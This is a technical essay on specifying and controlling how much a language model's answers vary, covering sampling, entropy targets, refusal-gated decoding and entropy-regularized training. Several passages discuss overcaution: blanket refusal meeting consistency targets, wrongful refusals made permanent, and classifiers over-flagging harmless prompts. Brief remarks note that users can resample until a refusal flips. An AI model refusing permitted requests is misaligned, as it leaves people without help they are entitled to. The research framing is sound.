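Raising the temperature can't close this gap either. The model's scores for its two most likely answers often differed by so much that the second almost never appeared. In some tasks the difference was more than 14. At a difference of 14, the second answer has a probability of less than one in a million at temperature 1 and about 0.09% at temperature 2, the highest the interface allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17. Asking the model to work through a sampling procedure didn't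 help much, because the "random" number it wrote down was one it was already likely to produce.

Post-training made this problem worse. In the three families where Jang and colleagues could compare the pretrained model with the finished assistant, the average error rose from about 0.20 to between 0.34 and 0.54. In OLMo 2, it was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The last two stages together added more error than fine-tuning did, but they had little effect on Parikh's one-word answers. Rewards may therefore matter more for requests like these than for one-word requests such as naming a tree.

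### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

In some games, a player has to decide how often to make each move and then make the moves unpredictably. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested these two skills separately, using newer models than GPT-4o. The game was a version of matching pennies, in which Row wants the two choices to match and Column wants them to differ. In one version, the prizes were as follows:

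| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $80, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

If Row always plays Top, hoping to win $80, Column can play Right every time, leaving Row with $10. To avoid this, Row should choose a mix that gives Column no reason to prefer either side. If Row plays Top with probability *p*, Column expects 10*p* + 20(1 − *p*) dollars from Left and 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*) from Right. These are equal when *p* is one half. Likewise, if Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row expects 80*q* + 10(1 − *q*) from Top and 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*) from Bottom, which are equal when *q* is one eighth. The $80 prize should therefore change only how Column plays.

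Foster tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When they reasoned before answering, all six played Top in 95 to 99.7% of their turns as Row in games with this pattern of prizes. People made the same mistake in an earlier experiment, choosing Top 96% of the time. Foster read a sample of the replies. In many, the model had calculated the right mix but then argued for a single move, and one reply from Gemma 4 included the words "But since I have to pick one".

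That reasoning has some merit, because the prompt described a one-time decision, and both moves earn the same on average against an opponent who plays the right mix of moves. It becomes a problem when thousands of copies of a model all choose the same move and an opponent learns to expect it.

To test only whether models could follow given probabilities, Foster removed the opponent and told the models how often to choose each of two letters, with probabilities from 1% to 99%. Whenever the two probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely letter, and Luna did so in all but six of 960 replies. At 50/50, Gemini's choices varied with the order of the options. It chose the letter that the instruction named first in 35% of replies when that letter came first in the list of options and in 67% when it came second, which averaged to an almost perfect 51%.

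Showing the models their previous choices made the totals more accurate but did not make the choices more random. With a 50/50 target, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw one choice could usually guess the next. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences of ten choices contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce such an even split in only about 12.

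Foster then gave the models a function that returns a random number between 0 and 1, which they could compare with the probability they wanted. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the frequencies of the models' choices and the right frequencies.

| Model | Stated odds, without the function | Stated odds, with the function | Game, with the function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
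| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |

With the function, the errors for stated odds were 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others, which Foster sampled more often. Chance alone would produce errors of about this size. The function helped less in the game because using it was optional. When one of Row's prizes was larger than the rest, Gemma 4 requested a random number in 7% of its decisions, while Haiku did so in nearly all of them. Nemotron requested one in 94% but still played the wrong mix as Column. Foster estimates that an opponent who had studied past choices could earn 4 to 14% more than the equilibrium amount against Gemini and the three open models, with no clear gain against Haiku or Luna.

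### When a random-number function is enough

A random-number function solves the problem when the options and their probabilities are already settled and the model uses the result. It works for rolling a die, drawing a raffle winner from a list of names, or choosing among five equally good bakeries. If the model has to set the probabilities itself, it may set them badly, and the function won't correct them.

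A story doesn't come with a list of options, but a model could write 20 plots and use the function to pick one, which would give up to 4.3 bits of entropy. That would be better than always telling the same story. But if the model writes the same 20 plots for every user, thousands of users will still share them.

The draw also determines only the plot, so the model still chooses the names, images and phrasing in its usual way. Matthews and Hamilton's prompts varied the subject far more than a draw from 20 plots would, yet every model put "light" in more than 40% of its poems. To vary these details as well, a developer has to change the prompts and sampling throughout the writing, or train the model to make more varied choices.

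## Writing down how much variation each kind of request should have

A developer who wants steady facts and varied stories from the same model has to define both precisely enough that two testers would agree on whether the model has succeeded. A specification can do this with four parts:

- a rule that assigns each prompt to a kind of request, such as one of the eight categories from Jain and colleagues
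- a function that extracts the feature that matters from each response, such as the verdict, claim, stance or plot
- a target for the answer entropy of that feature
- a quality condition that every sample must meet

The choice of function determines the answer classes, so it can decide the result by itself. In an example from *Beyond One Output*, a model asked to name a Greek god or goddess consistently chose Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and varied only the phrasing. The answer entropy is zero if the function extracts the name, but well above zero if it compares whole sentences.

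The function must also handle responses that contain no usable answer. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a study of models that draw outcomes from a stated distribution, puts all invalid responses in an extra class with a target probability of zero. An outcome with extra words around it counts as invalid, so "I rolled a 4!" would fail. That makes sense if a program reads the answer, but it is too strict for someone playing a board game.

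Without a quality condition, a model could meet its entropy target with useless answers. Refusing everything satisfies any limit on how much verdicts vary, and nonsense can be measured as variety. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) measured the entropy of the meanings of comments on news articles at increasingly high temperatures. The entropy rose from 0.67 to 1.83, then fell to 0.12 as the comments turned into random characters, because the model that compared them usually judged two pieces of nonsense to be similar. If each string of nonsense had been put in its own class, the entropy would have risen instead. The developer should therefore count only the samples that meet the quality condition when the aim is variety, but count all samples when the aim is consistency, since a garbled answer to one user in fifty is also an inconsistency.

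### Ceilings, floors and reference distributions

Refusals and factual answers need a ceiling, or maximum, on answer entropy. The ceiling should be above zero, even though zero would be simpler, because a model that samples its tokens rarely reaches exactly zero entropy, and no finite test could confirm that it had.

Creative work needs a minimum answer entropy, but a model can meet that minimum and still strongly favor one answer. Suppose a model uses a river in half of its metaphors for time and spreads the other half evenly over 1,000 other images. The entropy is about 6 bits, equivalent to 63 equally likely images, yet half of all users get the river. A developer who wants to prevent this can also limit the share of the most common answer, for example to 10%.

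For random choices, the target should limit the total variation distance between the model's distribution and a reference distribution, which gives the right probability for each answer. An entropy target isn't enough because different distributions can have the same entropy. For example, if a model should answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, the right entropy is 0.88 bits, but a model that swaps the two percentages has the same entropy.

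Some random choices should produce little variety. Arabi and colleagues asked a small Qwen2.5 model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. The right distribution has an entropy of 0.05 bits, while the model's is about 0.9, so the model would have passed a test for high entropy.

Even a perfect sampler won't match the reference exactly in a short test. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads differs from 50% by 4 percentage points on average. Arabi and colleagues therefore subtract the distance a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The specification should state that its tolerance applies to the model's underlying probabilities, not to the raw frequencies in a small test.

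### Five requests

The table applies the four parts to five requests. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Request | Kind | Feature | Target | Quality condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix? | Safety-related question | Full answer, partial answer or refusal | At most 0.011 bits | Warns against the dangerous combinations |
| What year did this bridge open? | Fact | The year or years given, with any stated doubt | At most 0.081 bits | Correct, or as doubtful as the evidence |
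| Should I pay my daughter for good grades? | Contested advice | Stance and main options | At most 0.14 bits | Gives the best reason for each option |
| Write a story about a lighthouse keeper. | Creative writing | Plot | At least 4.3 bits | Coherent and about a lighthouse keeper |
| Roll a six-sided die. | Random choice | Number | One sixth each, within a distance of 0.02 | One whole number from 1 to 6 |

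With two answer classes, the three ceilings allow the less common answer in 1 sample in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. The safety ceiling is the strictest because a user can keep asking until the verdict changes. The floor of 4.3 bits is equivalent to 20 equally likely plots.

A model that refuses the question about cleaners every time stays within the ceiling on variation and fails only the quality condition, so the developer has to report both results.

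### Stable meaning and free wording

*Beyond One Output* (2026) reports interviews with 13 people who study or work with language models, ten of them PhD students. Interviewees building complex systems for end users saw randomness as a liability. They wanted the meaning and logic of responses to stay the same, but the style and phrasing could vary. The paper credits this point to one interviewee, so it is weak evidence of what developers in general want.

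Other interviewees needed variety. Five used models to generate data, and overly uniform results were a serious problem for them. One wanted responses to match the distribution of what real people say. Between them, the 13 interviewees had uses for ceilings and floors on variation, and for reference distributions.

But they had no common way of measuring variation in text. One had noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet could have many different plots but always featured a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered whether that made the stories similar. A specification can set separate targets for how much the plots and the names should vary, and these stories would meet only the target for plots.

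A request can also combine a ceiling with a floor. Suppose a parent asks for a simple explanation of why the sky is blue. The explanation, that air scatters blue light more than red, could have a ceiling of 0.08 bits, while the comparison used to illustrate it could have a floor of 3 bits, equivalent to eight equally likely comparisons. The wording may vary but needs no target, because a floor would only push the model toward odd synonyms.

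Two targets can conflict if one feature depends on the other. If suggested treatments for pain vary, the warnings have to vary with them, so a ceiling on variation in the list of warnings would be a mistake. The developer can instead set the ceiling on a yes-or-no feature that records whether the response includes every warning that applies to the treatments it suggests.

### Why token entropy and text entropy are poor targets

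Token entropy is an unreliable target for variety, even though developers can calculate it directly from the model's probabilities. A model can give one token nearly all the probability at each step and still produce a varied set of answers. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write lists of hundreds of numbers that followed stated probabilities. In one task, the number 4 should have appeared 20% of the time and eight other numbers 10% each. DeepSeek-V3's frequencies were off by an average of 1.1 percentage points per number, although models of its type generally gave the top token at each step a probability above 90%. The test covers variety within one response, so it doesn't show how the model would answer separate requests for one number.

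Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, object to using token entropy or whole-text entropy for problems with checkable answers. Token entropy doesn't measure whether the finished solution is right, and a model can raise it by choosing among plausible next words that lead to mistakes. Whole-text entropy covers the entire solution but counts right and wrong solutions alike. There are far more ways to be wrong than right, so increasing it tends to add errors.

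Their alternative, effective entropy, counts only responses that a checker accepts:

*H*eff = −∑ *r(o)* *p(o)* log₂ *p(o)*

The sum runs over all possible responses *o*. *p(o)* is the probability of a response, and *r(o)* is 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. If *Z* is the total probability of accepted responses, the formula is equivalent to

*H*eff = *Z* × (entropy among accepted responses) − *Z* log₂ *Z*

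Effective entropy therefore mixes accuracy with variety, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time, with 100 bits of entropy among its correct responses, and another is right 50% of the time, with 110 bits. The first scores 60.4 and the second 55.5, although the second has more varied correct responses. The formula also counts two wordings of the same solution as different responses, so many of those 100 bits could come from differences in phrasing.

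In the experiments, rewarding effective entropy worked better than rewarding ordinary entropy. The researchers trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy, 1.5B | Average accuracy, 7B | At least one success in 32, 1.5B | At least one success in 32, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 48.4% | 58.9% | 70.1% | 77.2% |
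| With a reward for ordinary entropy | 48.7% | 59.2% | 69.5% | 76.9% |
| With a reward for effective entropy | 50.6% | 61.1% | 71.6% | 78.5% |

Higher accuracy could explain these gains without any increase in variety, so Fu and colleagues also measured solution strategies. They took 441 problems that the 7B model had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts under both standard and effective-entropy training, and compared eight correct solutions per problem from each version. After removing the final answers, they grouped solutions with similar reasoning. Effective-entropy training raised the average number of strategies per problem from 2.31 to 2.68, and the effective number from 1.97 to 2.24. The increase is modest, but higher accuracy can't explain it, because the comparison used the same number of correct solutions from each version.

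This comparison is closer than effective entropy to what a specification should contain. It identifies a feature of each answer (the strategy), keeps only the answers that meet a quality condition (a correct final answer) and measures how much the feature varies among them. The specification can then set a separate target for the share of correct answers. The evidence covers only mathematics and fairly small models, and the checker accepts right answers with faulty reasoning. Stories have no such checker, so a person or another model has to judge them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) takes a similar approach to creative writing, with a learned function that groups responses by meaning and a separate reward for quality.

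### Comparing a model's entropy with human writing

Another possible standard is the unpredictability of human writing. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own text with its log loss on human text. Log loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token in the human text. A model is calibrated if the two are equal. Its text tends to become incoherent if its entropy is higher than its log loss, and repetitive if it is lower.

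The researchers gave models the openings of Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs, and compared the models' continuations with the human ones. They mainly tested pretrained models that had not yet been trained as assistants. The models' entropy per token was too high and grew as the text got longer. One explanation is that sampling occasionally picks a rare token. Few texts in the training data continue from there, so the model's next predictions are less certain, which makes another rare token more likely.

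Larger models were hardly better calibrated on prose. Calibration error scaled with model size to the power of about −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. Even with an exponent of −0.1, cutting the error to a tenth would take 10 billion times as much training data, assuming that data and model size grow together. At −0.3, it would take about 2,000 times as much.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model of rare words. In it, the chance of generating a token that appeared only once in training is proportional to *m*^(1/α − 1), where *m* is the amount of training data and α measures how quickly word frequency drops from common words to rare ones. For prose, α is about 1, so the exponent is near zero and more data barely lowers the chance. For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is about −0.33 and more data lowers the chance noticeably. The prediction fits the measurements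 fairly well, but three datasets are too few to confirm it.

Lower temperatures, top-k and top-p reduce the excess entropy by making unlikely tokens rarer. Those tokens include many that people use, so the log loss rises, which means the model covers less of human writing. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, also raises the log loss, and it left the largest models with too little entropy. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle become calibrated without raising the log loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position.

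Entropy calibration is useful for detecting text that is too erratic or too repetitive, but it can't replace targets for particular features. Suppose 90% of people choose the first of two endings for a story, and a model chooses each half the time. The model's entropy is one bit. Its log loss is also one bit, because it gives every human choice a probability of one half, so it is perfectly calibrated even though its distribution is wrong. Human writing is also a poor standard for facts and refusals, since people disagree about dates and about whom to help.

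### Why the target should apply to each prompt

A model can meet an average target while behaving wrongly on almost every prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are factual questions and half are requests for stories, and the developer specifies only an average answer entropy of 2 bits.

| Model | Entropy on facts | Entropy on stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady facts, varied stories | 0 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
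| The same variation everywhere | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Erratic facts, one story | 4 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Separate averages for facts and stories would catch the last two models. But as with average refusal rates, an average within one kind of request can still hide a few erratic prompts. A model that always gives the same verdict on 92 safety prompts and is equally likely to give either verdict on eight others has an average entropy of only 0.08 bits. A better ceiling might require at least 99% of prompts to stay below 0.011 bits and none to exceed 0.1. For stories, the developer could require at least 95% of prompts to reach the floor, so that writing 500 different plots about dragons can't make up for repeating the same plot about lighthouses.

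### Who chooses the reference distribution

Sometimes the request determines the reference distribution. A fair die gives each face equal probability, and a user may state the odds for a raffle. Choosing a distribution is harder when the prompt leaves out a detail about people, because several may seem reasonable.

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) asked six leading models to create a CEO in the United States, 30 times each. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between two gender categories would give 50%. All six models exceed all three figures, so they produce too many women whichever standard is used. But a model that made 40% of its CEOs women would have too many by the first standard and too few by the other two.

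Zheng and colleagues argue that population statistics aren't a target until someone gives a reason to follow them. The developer has to decide what the generated characters are for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which categories and data to use. For ordinary fiction set in a named country, the researchers choose the country's residents, weighted equally. The researchers would use the demographics of current chief executives only for a purpose such as simulating the workforce, because those demographics partly reflect past barriers to education and promotion. Someone who wants realistic fiction could disagree, but would have to defend realism about the workforce as the goal.

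The choice of target shares can greatly change the results. Zheng and colleagues had models generate 51,840 characters across 12 places and six roles, then measured how far the characters' shares in each category were from the residents' shares, on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' overall scores ranged from 0.508 to 0.606. Comparing the same characters with equal shares for every category instead changed the individual scores by an average of 0.279 to 0.355, depending on the model.

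A reference based on a real population also needs a date and a definition of who belongs to that population. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) compares generated Korean personas with official statistics from 19 different months and under several definitions of the population, to see how much the measured distance depends on the date and the definition.

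*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) requires an explicit target for generated images. A language model lists the relevant groups and estimates their shares. The target can be equal shares, or the average of equal shares and the estimated ones. If the model estimates two groups at 80% and 20%, the average is 65% and 35%. People can challenge an explicit target, but the language model still chooses the groups, so someone needs to check its list.

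Matching the whole population may not be enough either. In the example from Wu and Bodhwani, a model swaps two groups' opinions, and its distance from the reference is zero overall but 0.6 within each group. Setting a target for each group would reveal the error, but small groups provide little data. If a survey of 1,000 people is divided into 50 equal groups, each group has 20 people, and an estimate of 50% for one group has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

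### When the rule picks the wrong kind

A good target does harm if the model applies it to the wrong prompt. If the rule classifies a question about a bridge as creative writing, the floor on variation rewards the model for giving different years. Jain and colleagues tested something similar by asking models for different responses without saying what should differ. On questions with one correct answer, the models gave about two different answers in five responses. When the instructions matched the category each model had chosen for the question, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet kept to one answer.

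People don't always agree on the category either. Two of the researchers independently classified 200 prompts from three datasets and disagreed on 11, and six prompts fit no category. A specification therefore needs a default for unclear cases. Jain and colleagues suggest letting the model behave as usual when a prompt falls outside their categories.

When a prompt might fit two categories, the default should depend on which mistake is worse. If varying the answer to a factual question does ten times as much harm as repeating a story, the developer should apply the floor on variation only when the prompt is more than 10/11, or about 91%, likely to be a request for a story. Ceilings on variation in factual claims and safety verdicts can apply to every category. A story that mentions a real bridge could then vary its plot freely, and a classification error would be less likely to change the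 year the bridge opened.

The rule also has to be consistent. If a model classifies prompts by sampling and calls the same prompt a factual question in 90% of samples and creative writing in 10%, it will use the wrong variation target for one user in ten. A developer can prevent this by storing the category for each prompt or by using a classifier that doesn't sample.

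## Producing the intended variation: prompts, decoding and training

A developer can change how much a model's answers vary by changing the prompt, changing how the software samples tokens, or training the model. Prompting works with almost any model. The other two methods require more access. Several providers no longer let developers set even the temperature, and training requires the model's weights or a provider's fine-tuning service.

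### Asking for the right kind of difference

Jain and colleagues sorted requests into eight categories and built a prompting method around these categories. The model first picks a request's category, and the software then adds an instruction for that category. For a mathematics problem, the instruction is to use a different strategy, with a reminder that only one answer is correct. For a story, it is to change elements such as genre, theme and point of view. For a factual question, it is to keep the answer the same and vary only the wording.

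The researchers compared these instructions with a plain request for a different response. In one version of the test, the model wrote five responses at once. In the other, it wrote one and then received four requests for another, with its earlier responses still in the conversation. Three language models judged how many of the five responses differed in the way that mattered for the category. The table shows the averages for Claude 4 Sonnet when it wrote one response at a time.

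| Kind of request | Five separate samples at temperature 1 | Plain request for a different response | Instruction for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Problem with a checkable solution | 1.04 | 1.38 | 2.49 |
| Open-ended problem or design | 1.40 | 4.02 | 4.94 |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | 1.13 | 1.57 | 3.13 |
| Creative writing | 1.47 | 2.98 | 4.62 |
| Advice or opinions | 1.25 | 2.98 | 4.11 |

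The plain request doesn't specify what should change. On mathematics problems, Claude mostly kept the same method until the prompt included the category instruction to use a different one.

The low figure for facts is less useful than it looks. From the second response on, the model could see its earlier answer and was told to repeat it. Its first answer came from ordinary sampling, so two users could still get different years for the same bridge. Agreement within a conversation also didn't make the answers more accurate. When GPT-4o wrote all five responses at once, it gave only one answer to each factual question, compared with an average of 2.1 in separate samples, but it was right 28% of the time instead of 36%. Both percentages have standard errors of about 6 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

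The same limit applies to stories. If the model writes the same five plots for everyone, picking one at random for each user gives at most 2.3 bits of answer entropy, well below the minimum of 4.3 bits suggested earlier for the lighthouse story.

Variety also reduced quality somewhat. Judges scored responses from 1 to 5 against a checklist for each prompt. When GPT-4o wrote five responses at once with the category instructions, its average fell from 4.78 to 4.45 for creative writing and from 4.41 to 3.39 for encyclopedia questions. Jain and colleagues call the overall loss negligible, which seems fair for creative writing but not for encyclopedia questions. Length may explain part of the drop, because the five responses shared a limit of 1,024 tokens.

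For some prompts, the instructions reduced variety. The researchers plotted the embeddings of a few sets of responses and measured the area each set covered. For "Output a hard question to humanity", GPT-4o's area grew from 9 to 53, but Claude's shrank from 80 to 52 and Gemini's from 75 to 43. Claude's area also halved when the prompt asked for three words describing a good government. In these cases, the models that lost variety had started with a lot of it. These examples are only illustrations, because the researchers chose the prompts by hand and measured each area from a handful of responses. Still, they are a good reason to test the method on each model before using it.

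The instruction for advice raises a different problem. When asked whether cities should prioritize cars or public transit, all three commercial models favored transit by default. With the category instruction, some responses favored cars. This counts as a success under the method, but for contested questions it would be better to instruct the model to give the main views in every response, for the reasons given earlier.

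### Settling the refusal before sampling the rest

Raising the temperature to get more varied stories also makes refusals less reliable. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, separate the two by checking for a refusal before any sampling starts:

1. The software begins a response with greedy decoding. After each token, it compares the text with a list of phrases that open the model's refusals.
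2. If the text no longer fits any of these phrases, the software discards it and samples a new response to the original prompt at the high temperature.
3. If the text continues to fit, the software finishes the greedy response and returns it.

For example, "I" could be the start of "I cannot help", so the check continues. "I recommend" doesn't match any refusal, so sampling begins. A few tokens are usually enough to decide because refusals tend to start the same way. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B began 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts under greedy decoding with "I'm sorry, but I".

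The discarded text has no effect on the sampled response, so any prompt that passes the check gets the same distribution of responses as it would without the check. Of the layers described earlier, the method removes entropy only from the decision to refuse.

Howard and colleagues tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts. At temperature 2, with filters that removed the least likely tokens, ordinary sampling preserved 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding. The check raised this to 98.3%. It helped more when a user asked repeatedly. In ten samples without the check, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal, compared with 1.5% to 11.9% with it. For prompts that the models answered, the check increased the median response time by 2 to 4%.

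A separate safety classifier could make the same decision, but the ones in the study flagged too many prompts. On one benchmark, a classifier triggered greedy decoding for up to 77% of the prompts that the model would have answered, which would make harmless answers repetitive. The refusal check let answers vary for at least 98.1% of such prompts, averaged over each model and benchmark.

Most of the remaining failures came from refusals with unusual openings. The check missed Qwen2.5 7B's refusals on 20% of the prompts it refused, and about a fifth of the resulting samples were not refusals. A variant of the method also uses the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, which predicts a greedy refusal very accurately. This variant skips the check in clear cases and adds at most 0.5% to the median response time.

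The protection works in only one direction. If the greedy response is an answer, the software samples freely and may still produce a refusal, so a parent who asks which cleaners are dangerous to mix could occasionally be refused. A developer could reduce this by resampling whenever a refusal follows a greedy answer. The method also makes wrongful refusals permanent. If a model refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding but would answer it in 40% of samples, the check blocks all of those answers. Howard and colleagues leave it to training to determine what a model should refuse.

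### Choosing a varied set from a pool

When a user wants several options, a developer can generate many candidates and choose a good set from them. Independent samples often repeat an idea because each is drawn without regard to the others. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) scores whole sets using a determinantal point process, a probability model that favors sets whose members are individually good and unlike one another.

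For a set of two responses, the weight is

*weight(a, b)* = *κ(a)* × *κ(b)* × (1 − *s*²)

where *κ* (kappa) measures quality and *s* is the similarity of the two embeddings, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. In the paper, *κ* is the model's own probability for the response, raised to a power that sets the balance between quality and variety. Two identical responses have a weight of zero. Larger sets use the determinant of a matrix, which measures the volume that the embeddings span.

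Suppose a pool contains three metaphors for time. Two compare time to a river and have quality scores of 1 and 0.9, and the third compares it to a thief and has a score of 0.5. The river metaphors have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the thief metaphor.

| Pair | Calculation | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rivers | 1 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.95²) | 0.088 | 9% |
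| Better river and thief | 1 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3²) | 0.455 | 48% |
| Other river and thief | 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.3²) | 0.410 | 43% |

The thief metaphor appears in 91% of the chosen pairs, although it is the weakest of the three. If the software then shows each user one member of the pair at random, about 45% of users see the thief. If the software instead chose one metaphor per user, with probability proportional to quality, 21% would see it.

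The method can't select an idea that the model never generated, which seriously limited it in one of the paper's tests. The task was to turn ambiguous questions into database queries. For example, a request for employees with managers in the New York office could mean that the managers work there or that the employees do. The researchers generated 200 queries for each question and selected three. On average, the pools of 200 contained at most 42% of the valid readings, and the three selected queries covered just over half of those, or about 22% of the total. Perfect selection could at most have doubled that, so further progress would require a more varied pool.

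A more varied set can also contain more bad answers. The researchers selected ten solutions for each of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With the setting that most favored variety, at least one of the ten was right for 91.5% of problems, compared with 92.5% for ordinary sampling. But only 50% of individual solutions were right, down from 68%. This drop does little harm if a checker tests all ten, but a student who reads one at random is much more likely to get a wrong solution.

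The pools also take a long time to generate. In a test with open-ended text, the researchers generated 400 candidates to select ten, and generating them took far longer than selecting.

### Why training for reward narrows the answers

Prompts and decoding add computation to every response, while training changes what the model produces by default. The most common kind of reinforcement learning tends to reduce variety, even when several answers earn the same reward.

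Suppose a model gives a common right answer with probability 50%, a rarer right answer with 30% and a wrong answer with 20%. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.8. The model has a score for each answer, which the softmax turns into a probability. A policy gradient update, the basis of most of these methods, changes the score of answer *a* on average by

step size × *p(a)* × (*r(a)* − average reward)

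where *p(a)* is the answer's probability and *r(a)* its reward. With a step size of 1, the common right answer's score rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, and the rarer one's rises by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Both earned the same reward, but the model produces the common one more often, so training reinforces it more often.

| | Common right answer | Rarer right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
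| After one update | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| When wrong answers are down to 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

The last row assumes many small updates that each follow the average exactly. Entropy falls from 1.49 bits to 0.48. About half of that loss comes from removing the wrong answer and half from the growing imbalance between the two right answers. The penalty described earlier for moving away from the starting model counteracts this imbalance. Real training uses a few samples at a time, so a rare answer may also become less likely because no sample happens to contain it.

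Low entropy then slows further learning. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that the size of the policy gradient can't exceed twice the model's entropy. When entropy is close to zero, the updates are tiny, even if the model still gets the question wrong. Researchers call this entropy collapse. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, cite a finding by Cui and colleagues that test performance during such training follows the formula *R* = −*a*eᴴ + *b*, where *H* is the token entropy and *a* and *b* depend on the set-up. Performance improves as entropy falls but can't rise above *b* − *a*, the value at zero entropy.

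### What an entropy bonus adds

A standard remedy is to maximize the reward plus an entropy bonus, which is λ (lambda) times the entropy. For a single choice, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(*r(a)*/λ). In the example above, a λ of 0.2 would give the two right answers 49.8% each and the wrong one 0.3%. The bonus therefore prevents the collapse and also evens out the two right answers.

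But language models choose among a huge number of tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. Suppose only one token earns a reward of 1 and λ is 0.1. With 100 tokens, the best policy gives the right one a probability of 99.6%. With 100,000, that probability falls to 18%, because the entropy gained by spreading probability over so many wrong tokens outweighs the reward.

Shen proves more generally that the possible loss from an entropy bonus grows with vocabulary size and response length, and shrinks when more responses are correct. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, an ordinary entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

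Shen's method, AEnt, therefore calculates entropy over only the model's most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. This encourages the model to choose among plausible tokens without rewarding nonsense. In the same simulation, the restricted bonus still helped when few actions were optimal.

AEnt also adjusts λ during training. In one of Shen's runs with a fixed λ, the entropy was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after about 200 steps, and performance stopped improving. AEnt sets a band for the entropy instead and updates λ with the rule

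new λ = λ − β × min(*H* − *H*low, 0) + β × min(*H*high − *H*, 0)

where *H* is the current restricted entropy, *H*low and *H*high are the edges of the band, and β (beta) controls the speed of adjustment. Suppose the band runs from 0.20 to 0.40, λ is 0.010 and β is 0.02.

| Current entropy | First adjustment | Second adjustment | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.002 | 0 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
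| 0.55 | 0 | −0.003 | 0.007 |

An entropy of 0.10 is 0.10 below the band. The first minimum is −0.10, and subtracting 0.02 × (−0.10) raises λ by 0.002. When entropy is above the band, λ falls, so training puts more weight on reward. The rule also keeps λ between fixed limits so that one large swing can't push it too far. In Shen's tests on mathematics, AEnt consistently outperformed the baselines, while an ordinary entropy bonus added little to standard training.

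### Encouraging exploration on hard questions

Zhang and colleagues found that using a single entropy band for both easy and hard questions can be a mistake. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a stronger entropy bonus improved accuracy on competition problems but reduced it on grade-school problems. With a very strong bonus, accuracy dropped suddenly on both, and the responses became much longer.

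The researchers' method, adaptive entropy regularization, measures the difficulty of each question during training. The model writes a group of responses, and the share that are right gives its accuracy *g*. If *g* is below a chosen threshold ρ (rho), the question gets a bonus of strength

λ = α × (ρ − *g*) / ρ

Otherwise it gets none. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the model writes eight responses. If all eight are wrong, the bonus is at its full strength, α. If one is right, *g* is 0.125 and the bonus is 0.75α. If four or more are right, the bonus is zero.

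The method sets its entropy target as a fraction of the entropy at the start of training, because starting entropy varies with the model, the data and the temperature. If the fraction is one half, a run that starts at 0.8 has a target of 0.4, and a run that starts at 0.3 has a target of 0.15. After each step, α rises by a fixed amount if the entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount if it is above.

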